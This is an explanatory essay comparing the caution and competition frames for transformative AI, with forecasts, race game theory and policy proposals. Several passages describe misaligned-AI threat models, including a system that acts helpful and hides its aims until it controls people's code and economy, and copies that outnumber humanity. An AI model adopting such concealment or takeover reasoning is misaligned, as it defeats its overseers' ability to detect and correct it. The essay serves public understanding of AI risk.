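# The caution frame for transformative AI, compared with the competition frame

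## What the two frames are and where they come from

The caution frame and the competition frame are two ways of deciding what to do before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who take the caution frame think the main priority is to avoid a rushed or reckless transition. Those who take the competition frame care most about which country, company or group leads the development. Holden Karnofsky named and contrasted the two in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes.

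Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for proven ways to improve health in poor countries. His post comes near the end of a series arguing that this century could be the most important in human history. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he wrote the series because Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent based on that hypothesis, and nobody had set out the whole argument in one place where a sceptic could read and criticise it. The frames therefore come from a funder who had to work out which projects would help and which would do damage.

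### The claims underneath

The argument starts from AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), called this PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could be one system or many working together. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", since something narrower would be enough for his purposes.

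Karnofsky thought people might build PASTA with roughly the methods of the time. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure slightly strengthened or weakened connections in an artificial neural network, until the program reliably picked good moves. In the same way, some AIs could learn to write papers or criticise designs, others could learn to judge whether a paper is original or mistaken, and "manager" AIs could divide up the work. Karnofsky expected this to happen through many separate systems, each with its own source of revenue, rather than through one deliberate project. Their combined abilities would one day cover everything that had needed a human. If he was right, it may be harder to say who got there first than it usually is in a race.

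He argued that PASTA could lead to a productivity explosion. Research depends on human minds, whose supply grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at higher speeds, and they would come up with ways to make more and better PASTA systems, which would have more ideas in turn. In the interview, he suggested that progress we might expect to take 100,000 years could take ten years, or one. In his view, ordinary computers have not started this loop because they do only some of the work of innovation, and the part humans still do limits its speed.

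Karnofsky thought PASTA might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. But his argument does not depend on this, because systems only as good as humans at making more PASTA would be enough for an explosion.

The last claim is the strangest. An explosion of this kind could soon produce technologies such as digital people (computer simulations that behave just as the person would) and then a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and stays stable for billions of years. Whoever or whatever shaped the transition might therefore shape everything after it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a companion post on the burden of proof, put rough odds on the chain:

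- a chance of about two thirds that transformative AI arrives this century;
- if it does, at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events;
- if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create the stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

Multiplying these probabilities gives at least one in three for the first two steps and at least one in six for all three, which is far from certain. Someone who rejects the last step still has reason to care how the transition goes, but for them the stakes are closer to those of a very large industrial revolution than to the fate of a galaxy.

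Understanding the frames also requires the idea of alignment, which is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A misaligned system pursues objectives of its own. Alignment is difficult because designers train a system by rewarding results, and training produces a vast set of numbers in which nobody can simply look up the system's aims. Karnofsky imagined a system that receives a positive training signal whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology or making money often has that effect. The system might start to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its designers might not notice until it had become quite powerful. He compared this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

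### How and when, or who

People in the caution frame focus on how and when the technology arrives. They think many of the worst outcomes would come from building something like PASTA too fast or too carelessly, under pressure from rivals. Karnofsky ranked the possible transitions from worst, misaligned AI, to best, a world coordinated enough to delay irreversible steps while people decide what future they want. The actions he listed on Cold Takes follow from that ranking. One is to build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference that works to reduce the risk of military conflict. Another is to discourage governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research", and to press AI companies to think through the implications of their work before they publish it or scale it up. Going slower would leave more time for alignment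 research and negotiation.

The competition frame is about who makes the decisions. If country X develops PASTA first, its government will have a lot of control over how many new technologies are regulated, and the people running the leading laboratories will have unusual influence over those decisions. It matters a lot whether that government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use the technology to entrench one group in power. (Karnofsky admitted that there was no government he felt great about on that last point.) People who take this view would push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, and would support and speed up AI companies whose leaders are likely to decide wisely.

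One of Karnofsky's questions about a prospective leader was whether it would avoid locked-in outcomes and leave time for progress worldwide. People in the caution frame want nearly the same thing. The two camps can share this goal but differ over how to reach it. The caution camp tries to slow everybody down, while the competition camp tries to put the technology in the hands of someone who will choose to be patient.

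The competition frame is a strategy for the period before highly advanced technology exists. It differs from what Karnofsky called adversarial technological maturity, a world that already has such technology and in which coalitions race or fight for influence. A government could follow the competition frame, develop advanced AI long before anyone else, and then use its position to prevent that fight. A responsible country that declined to compete might make the fight more likely.

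Each frame is a way of judging which actions would help, not a forecast. Two people can therefore agree about when transformative AI will come and how much it will change the world, and still recommend opposite policies.

### One action, two verdicts

Suppose a company's leaders worry about misaligned AI, deal openly with governments and want the benefits to reach everyone. Should a donor give the company money that will bring each new level of AI capability forward by some months?

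In the competition frame, the gift looks good, perhaps the best use of the money. Somebody is going to lead, and the leader will have to decide which systems to release, which to keep secret and what to tell governments. On this view, it is better for these people to make those decisions than for whoever would otherwise lead.

In the caution frame, the same gift looks harmful. It brings the dangerous period closer for everyone and leaves less time to learn how to align the systems the company is hurrying to build. Good intentions offer little protection if nobody yet has the technical knowledge to carry them out. Rivals who see the company gaining may also speed up.

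Both sides can think the company's leaders are honest and able and still reach different verdicts, because they disagree about whether it matters more who is ahead in AI development or how much time is lost. Karnofsky had this sort of case in mind when he warned that a step one camp thinks vital can seem seriously harmful to the other.

He also saw that a person's frame does not determine which actions they support. Someone in the caution frame might want to move fast now, so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later and put alignment first. For that person the gift could be a good idea, provided that the lead turns out to be large enough and the country does slow down.

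### How sure Karnofsky was

He put "serious weight on both frames" and called the dichotomy "a simplification". He did not know which frame was more important and helpful, or whether either was. He added that many people, including him, are drawn to both.

He did worry that people would overrate the competition frame by default, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal disaster, and because speeding up a favoured company or country is exciting and often lucrative. He also expected them to be overconfident about who the good guys are. These are reasons to be wary of adopting the competition frame too easily, but they don't show that it is mistaken. A government may really be more dangerous than its rivals even if people enjoy opposing it.

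Much of Karnofsky's uncertainty came from not knowing how hard alignment will be. People who expect it to be very hard mostly favour caution. People who expect it to be easy, or who think the worry is confused, are often more drawn to competition, since they think whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, some above 95%, and others almost everywhere in between. The survey is decent evidence that the people who had thought most about the risk had not reached agreement, though it is poor evidence about the size of the risk itself.

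Even an answer about alignment would have left him with hard questions. He did not know whether transformative AI would come within 10 to 20 years or much later, whether the leading systems would improve suddenly or gradually, or whether to hope for government projects or private ones. He also asked what exactly a government or company should do once it could dramatically accelerate science. That question is a particular problem for the competition frame, because the value of winning depends on what the winner then does.

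### The 2021 forecast and the state of AI research in late 2026

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on several estimates, which he summarised in the companion post and in a Cold Takes overview of AI forecasting. One was a survey of AI researchers. Another, the "biological anchors" method, estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it. The "semi-informative priors" method considers only how long people had been trying to build such systems, how much they had invested, and their lack of success by then.

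| Estimate | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's own | more than 10% | about 50% (2060) | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% (2060) | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% (2060) | 20% |

Karnofsky was especially sceptical that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, because economic growth had been so steady. He was therefore mostly describing a choice for later decades when he set out the two frames.

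By late 2026 AI systems were doing a measurable share of AI research, though the leading companies gave different accounts of how much this had sped them up. OpenAI published its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported the company's estimate that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve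 the software that runs trained models. Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and added that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps with many parts of the work but the remaining parts still limit the overall pace.

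Outside evaluators have examined a third company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical pace. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The size of the effect is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and dropping to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

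None of this is PASTA, which would have to do all of the work. By Karnofsky's own argument, automating half of a laboratory's work would not bring it halfway to explosive progress, because the steps that still need people would limit the speed of the rest. But the loop he described as a hypothetical in 2021 now exists in a partial form that researchers can measure, ten years before the earliest date in his forecast, and his estimate of "more than 10%" by 2036 looks low.

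## The case for caution

Karnofsky based the caution frame on a judgement about which futures are worst. On Cold Takes he ranked four possible transitions from worst to best: misaligned AI, adversarial technological maturity, negotiation and governance, and a long period of reflection. If that ranking is right, and haste makes the two worst transitions more likely, then going slower looks wise even to someone with no opinion about which country or company should lead.

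### Four transitions, from worst to best

In the worst transition, AI systems with objectives of their own decide what happens. They might spread through space in pursuit of those objectives, and either drive humans extinct or just keep them out of the way. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that the worry still stands if no AI ever exceeds the most capable humans, because anyone with enough computers can copy software, and the copies could come to outnumber humanity. He wasn't sure that everyone would die, since such systems might give up very little by leaving humans one planet, but humans would no longer control the future.

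Haste adds to this risk partly because a misaligned system may give no warning. In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for such a system might be to do nothing wrong and be helpful while people handed it more of their code and economy. By the time its aims became clear, nobody would be able to take the power back. Researchers need methods that can detect such a system before it misbehaves, and those take time to develop. A company in a hurry may hand work over to AI before those methods exist.

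Even if researchers solve that problem and AI systems do what their owners want, the result could be adversarial technological maturity, a scenario in which several coalitions have such systems, or digital people, and can copy them without limit. Whoever copies and expands fastest gains the most influence, so each coalition has a reason to act hastily. Karnofsky feared that the least careful would soon outnumber everyone else and determine what much of the galaxy is like. A single ruler, or copies of that ruler, might stay in charge permanently. Rivals who expected this might attack early to prevent it, and nobody can predict how a war with such new technology would go.

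Even a small lead in AI could frighten other countries. Karnofsky argued in a 2023 Cold Takes post, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, that if AI packs hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, a country that gets powerful AI a few months early will have technology effectively hundreds of years ahead. This danger doesn't depend on anyone travelling to other stars. Writing about national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely.

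This struggle would come after advanced AI exists, whereas the competition frame is a strategy for the time before. Whether that strategy prevents the struggle depends a lot on how far ahead the winner finishes. If two governments race and finish within weeks of each other, they will enter the new period mistrustful and closely matched, which is about the worst way to enter it. If one finishes years ahead, there may be no fight, but everyone else will depend on how that government uses its position.

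Countries could prevent the struggle by making deals beforehand. Karnofsky's example was a rule that lets each country, or each person, create a certain number of digital people, who would have human rights and stay within a certain region of space. In the 2023 post he imagined two equally matched powers agreeing in advance to share their territory and resources. Both sides can gain from insurance against losing while neither knows who will win, but a side that has already won has much less reason to sign. Haste makes such deals harder, because negotiators may need years they don't have. Karnofsky did not know whether anybody could enforce such an agreement, and he had seen little work on the question. By 2025 he was wondering about the more modest aim of getting through the transition without big changes in the present balance of power, which rivals might find easier to accept.

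The best transition is a coordinated pause before any irreversible step, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the long reflection. It is also the most demanding, because one powerful coalition that refuses to wait could draw everyone else into a scramble.

### Three kinds of delay

The caution frame's advice is meant to keep the world out of the two bad transitions. Powers that trust each other can make deals and have less reason to strike first, so Karnofsky wanted people to build that trust and resist hawkish foreign policy. He also wanted less investment in AI. In Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, he worried that too much money arriving too fast would produce a lot of companies racing to build transformative AI with little regard for the risks.

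Impressive results attract more of that money, so as a rule of thumb he thought that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers a laboratory put out, the better. He also wanted companies to settle awkward questions early, such as when they would stop training more powerful models and whom they would tell if they had built something dangerous. Some people argue that hype helps society see what is coming. Karnofsky replied that people most easily conclude from it that AI is powerful and scary, so people like them had better be the ones to build it. If he is right, publicity about AI mostly leads people to adopt the competition frame.

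The rest of the advice concerns what people do with advanced AI once they have it. Nobody should use it, or the inventions that come from it, against rivals unless this turns out to be necessary to prevent something worse. This exception is wide, because a government about to use AI against a rival will nearly always believe it is preventing something worse. Everyone should also delay irreversible steps.

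Three different kinds of delay are involved here, and a person can want one without the others:

- Slower development means that more capable systems arrive later.
- Slower deployment means that people wait before putting the systems they have to work.
- Putting off irreversible decisions means, for example, that nobody claims other star systems or creates digital people who copy themselves until there is some agreement about the terms, however good the technology has become.

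Caution can mean slowing deployment, slowing development, or putting off irreversible decisions, and these can happen separately. A company could train new models as fast as possible but wait a year to release them. That would slow deployment and spare the public some mistakes, but development might go faster than ever if the company used the models for its own AI research. A country could put AI into every hospital and still forbid anyone to settle the galaxy. Of the three, slower development helps alignment researchers most, because it gives them longer to work before the systems become too powerful to experiment on safely. Putting off irreversible decisions does most to prevent adversarial technological maturity, and it gives up few of the benefits people want from AI soon.

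Fast AI development leaves little time to deal with its consequences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources beyond Earth. People would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. For example, a legislature might have to decide within a month who may own an asteroid, even if it would have preferred to wait ten years.

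### Whether anyone can slow AI down

None of this advice is much use if nobody can slow AI down, and for years many people who feared AI assumed that nobody could. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about what they expect from the technology, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that those who assumed this had given up too quickly. She described people who had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had found this very hard, yet dismissed the idea of not building the dangerous kind because it would mean coordinating too many people. Her strongest complaint was that they took on enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political ones as a reason to stop thinking.

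She used "slowing down" broadly, in a sense that could include less AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, or a halt to some kinds of work until people could be confident the work was safe.

Grace was partly answering the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), he compared the AI world to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Grace took three objections to a slowdown from him. The first is that it would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, handing the lead to worse ones. The second is that coordinating the whole world is very hard. The third is that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends in the AI companies, whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously there.

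Grace answered people who thought technology unstoppable with a list of valuable technologies that societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Human cloning and gene editing might make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned someone who had edited the genes of babies. Technologies can also stall when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

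Grace's list shows that people have sometimes held back valuable technologies, but it is weaker evidence that they will hold back transformative AI. A gene-edited child will not add anything to the economy for twenty years, whereas an AI company can start selling a new model in the week it is finished. The list also includes nuclear weapons, which the great powers built by the thousand before they agreed to limit them.

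She argued that much coordination works without the kind of treaty she thought people pictured, a worldwide one that everyone is always tempted to break. People around the world avoid eating sand because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea. Almost nobody wears Victorian dress, even among people who think it looks better, because it would be odd. If AI is likely to kill its builders along with everyone else, then spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed, and stigma or similar laws in many countries might add to it. She also asked who "we" were supposed to be. If the United States would gladly slow down but for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

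Grace answered the worry about betraying friends by pointing out that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and have no moral right to endanger it. In a 2023 article for TIME, she reported that nearly half of the more than 550 researchers in her survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if people built high-level machine intelligence. This is good evidence that a call for caution would find allies inside the field. But it counts against the sand argument, since many people who saw a serious danger were working in the field anyway.

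Grace thought even a temporary delay could be worthwhile. One extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, of which only a small fraction has to go into something useful, and public opinion can shift fast, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic was spreading. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI in the near term were a good idea, but said she could go either way and mainly wanted people to think about it. More people now do, and *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* noted growing calls for a pause after highly publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

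### Whether a race leaves any choice

The toughest objection Grace faced was that rivals will build the technology anyway, so a careful country or company has to race. She answered with three small games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. That is an ordinary arms race. In another version, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the last, building brings that disaster with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race carries on as before. A player's average payoffs are these:

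| | Arms race | Building always brings disaster | Building brings disaster half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, no matter what the rival does. When disaster is certain, staying out is always the better choice, so a rival's recklessness is no reason to join in. When the chance of disaster is 50%, the best move is to copy the rival, and two players who can talk to each other might both stay out.

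Grace wanted to show that people can be building AI very fast without being in an arms race. Her games do show this, but the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. With her other payoffs unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and always stay out if it is above 90%. Grace put the typical researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%, which would make this an arms race.

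The games treat extinction and defeat as equally bad, but extinction is arguably far worse. If it is ten times as bad, a player whose rival stays out should also stay out whenever the chance of disaster is above about 8%. But a player whose rival is already building should still build at anything up to 90%, because in this game the rival has already created the danger and a second builder adds nothing to it. In reality a second builder probably does add to the danger, and the TIME article mentions this as one of the things that would change the game. Even so, Grace's argument is much stronger for rivals who can still agree to stay out than for a player whose rival will not stop.

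Grace also made a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability and is a little more likely to misuse a victory, while unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The careful side still does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of coming first, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing. This is because its safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself, and a safer rival is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends heavily on that spillover, and racing could look better if the rival ignored the research or the careful side kept it secret. She called the models flawed in many ways, though better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

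A later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), compares AI developers to cities that are each trying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are doing it is a poor reason to join them. A reader objected that the competitors all live inside the same walls, so a city that leaves its own horse outside is no safer from the others. The objection is fair, and it means that restraint by one developer protects very little. It also means that each developer is risking everyone's lives, which gives everyone else a strong reason to interfere.

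Karnofsky himself came to doubt that the race is mainly a failure of coordination. He joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and has a large financial stake in the company because his wife co-founded it, so he is not a neutral source. He told 80,000 Hours that, all else equal, he would like AI to move more slowly, and he scored humanity's handling of it close to zero out of ten. But he thought too many of the players didn't want to slow down, because they didn't believe in the risks or perhaps didn't care. He expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

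In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Karnofsky opposed getting responsible companies to slow down while others carried on, though he could imagine a future in which pausing alone to sound the alarm was the best option left. This is a serious objection to restraint by one company, but a much weaker one to Grace's case for changing people's minds or for rules that bind everyone. He said in the same 2025 interview that the only way to be really safe was to get out of the race and have everybody comply with the same rules.

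### Why competition may be overrated

Karnofsky expected people to favour the competition frame partly because it is more exciting and lucrative, and partly because the dangers it emphasises are easier to fear. Most people can be frightened of falling behind a hostile country, but hardly anyone fears for the long-run future of the galaxy, and people who warn of misaligned AI tend to sound as though they are worried about *The Terminator*.

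Suspicion about motives settles little, though, because it could also apply to advocates of caution. Someone who has spent a career on alignment has a motive to think that alignment decides everything.

His point about overconfidence concerns motives, but it also changes how much a person should expect to gain from picking a side. Suppose a donor helps one company get ahead of another because she thinks its leaders are wiser, and she has a 60% chance of being right and a 40% chance of putting the worse company in front. If being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if she were certain. The harm from the extra haste is the same whether she is right or wrong, and it falls on everyone.

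Karnofsky had reason to think that judgements about who should build transformative AI first are often wrong. In Cold Takes he recalled seeing one person or company try to build it before another, saying this was for the good of the world, while the other said the same about them. Since they cannot both be the better choice, he suggested giving more trust to those willing to hurt their own chances of leading to protect everyone from misaligned AI. This is a sensible test, but those who pass it are more likely to fall behind.

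The argument from overconfidence is weaker for countries. Karnofsky thought it "arguably pretty clear" that non-authoritarian countries would be better leaders than authoritarian ones. In 2025 he said that keeping its lead was a legitimate goal for the United States, although he did not want it to use that lead to crush everyone else. He was more worried about what people would do to pursue that goal. Campaigners who told American policymakers how important AI was might prompt a national project that raced ahead with little caution. Other governments might then start their own projects, and some could raise public money more quickly than the United States.

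### How delay could make things worse

Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the ranking has a weakness, because some versions of adversarial technological maturity could be worse than misaligned AI. This could happen, for example, if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. Anyone who thinks that likely has a reason to care about who wins, even if they accept the rest of the caution frame.

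A ranking also doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another, which may matter when deciding whether to delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay cuts the chance of misaligned AI from 20% to 15% but raises the chance of a hostile struggle between coalitions from 20% to 30%. The delay is worthwhile only if misaligned AI is more than twice as bad as the struggle, with both measured against a good transition. Two people could agree on the order of the four transitions and still disagree about this delay.

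A delay might do that kind of harm in several ways. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky mentioned that the balance of power between countries could get worse, so that the "wrong" government leads when transformative AI arrives. He also mentioned the hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that builds up during the delay. If someone built an extremely powerful system in fifty years instead of tomorrow, many more people could run many more copies of it at once, and events would move faster. He still favoured avoiding acceleration, because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years and thought work on alignment, security and standards had barely begun. That is a good reason to want the next few years to go slowly, but it gets weaker as that work matures.

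Grace conceded that safety research may be more productive when researchers have more advanced systems to study, so if only a limited delay is possible, it might be better to save it for later.

A delay could also slow down safety research. Grace thought that ignorant regulators would be no great problem, since it takes far less understanding to obstruct an activity than to make it go well. But one person who replied to *We can prevent progress* pointed out that slowing AI is useful only if safety progress does not slow as well, and suspected that government red tape might hold back safety work even more than other AI work. Clumsy obstruction would still allow time for diplomacy and for the public to change its mind. But it would do much less to prevent misaligned AI, the outcome Karnofsky most wanted to avoid, if the same rules held up alignment research.

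## The case for competition

People in the competition frame worry that a delay could put power in worse hands. They argue that the first country or company to have transformative AI may gain a large economic and military advantage, and would then make the decisions that matter. Countries and companies differ greatly in how they would use such power, so changing who leads may affect the future more than changing how fast the technology arrives.

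### Why a lead could decide so much

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series he published after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. They included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

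Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to get through decades of military research in a few years. He thought a lead of one to three years could therefore be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

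Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also thinks recursive self-improvement could widen the gap.

History only partly supports the claim that a short lead in AI would be decisive. In a paper on international security, OpenAI pointed out that broad technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than any particular weapon. That makes a lead in general-purpose AI important, but such shifts have usually taken a long time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese AI, rejects the idea of a finish line and warns that a rival with slightly weaker models could still get ahead by deploying them faster. A short lead is decisive only if AI speeds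 up research and manufacturing about as much as Aschenbrenner expected.

Being first has already mattered on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. This is far from conquest, but being first let Anthropic decide who could repair their software first.

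The argument also holds only if it matters who leads. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. AI could do that work without refusing, which is why both men fear a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that he didn't know what the right values were, so he preferred democracies because people in them can experiment, compete and correct mistakes. This is a better argument than faith in any particular government, because it allows for the possibility that the winning democracy has a bad one.

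A simple calculation with invented numbers can show when these considerations give a reason to race. Suppose a future in which AI escapes human control is worth 0 and one shaped by the better side is worth 100. Suppose also that racing raises the better side's chance of leading from 50% to 70%, but the haste lowers the chance that humans stay in control by ten percentage points.

| Chance that humans stay in control | Value if the worse side leads | Expected value without racing | Expected value with racing |
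| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, or 80% with racing | 40 | 63 | 65.6 |
| 60%, or 50% with racing | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| 90%, or 80% with racing | 70 | 76.5 | 72.8 |

Racing is the better choice only in the top row, where control is likely and the two leaders are very different. If control is doubtful, a good leader who wins the race will often fail to control the AI. If the worse leader is not so bad, winning isn't worth the added danger. The case for competition therefore depends on both a fairly optimistic view of alignment and a pessimistic view of the rival.

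### What they proposed, and what followed

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build its computing clusters at home, bring AI laboratories closer to the military and intelligence services, and above all protect their secrets. In the summary of his series, Aschenbrenner (2024) complained that the laboratories were handing those secrets to China "on a silver platter". He hoped that an alliance of democracies could get about two years ahead and slow down at the most dangerous moments, perhaps by six months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He dismissed the idea of a treaty before that point as fanciful, because whoever broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

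OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University, and he then founded an AI investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion. The two-year American lead over China that he hoped for has not appeared. In May 2026, Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

He was right that China would compete hard, but he seems to have underestimated how much a shortage of chips would hold it back. He thought the chips China could already make were good enough, and that electricity would be the main limit on the largest clusters. Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for chip controls, so it has an interest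 in this conclusion. But executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also named the shortage as a main constraint.

Amodei's first proposal, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly and keeps key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries might find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

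By June 2026 Amodei was still urging democracies to form such a coalition, now in more detail. Members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate safety rules and renounce AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with them could join if they met the same standards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised the plan for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance that shuts out autocracies. The offer to admit other countries partly answers this criticism, but a government that would have to change its political system to qualify may see the offer as little different from a threat.

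The American government adopted the language of competition in July 2025. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and lead in diplomacy and security, including the export of American AI. A client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, explains that these goals are nonbinding. They include having agencies remove rules that might slow AI innovation. Trump's goal of dominance also differs from Aschenbrenner's goal of a lead, because a country that means to maintain its lead has no obvious point at which to give up some of it by slowing down.

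Supporters of competition disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China. The administration resumed sales there of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reported that this angered national security experts in Washington. Some defenders of such sales argue that the United States wins when the world runs on American technology. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The two sides judge the same sale differently because the defenders are competing for customers, while opponents such as Amodei are competing to have the most capable systems.

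Amodei made his most complete statement of the case for competition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared in one country in about 2027. His answer included much that worries people in the caution frame, such as AI with hostile aims of its own, terrorists with biological weapons and mass unemployment. But he thought it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from those countries for a few years, so that democracies could use the time they gained to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably.

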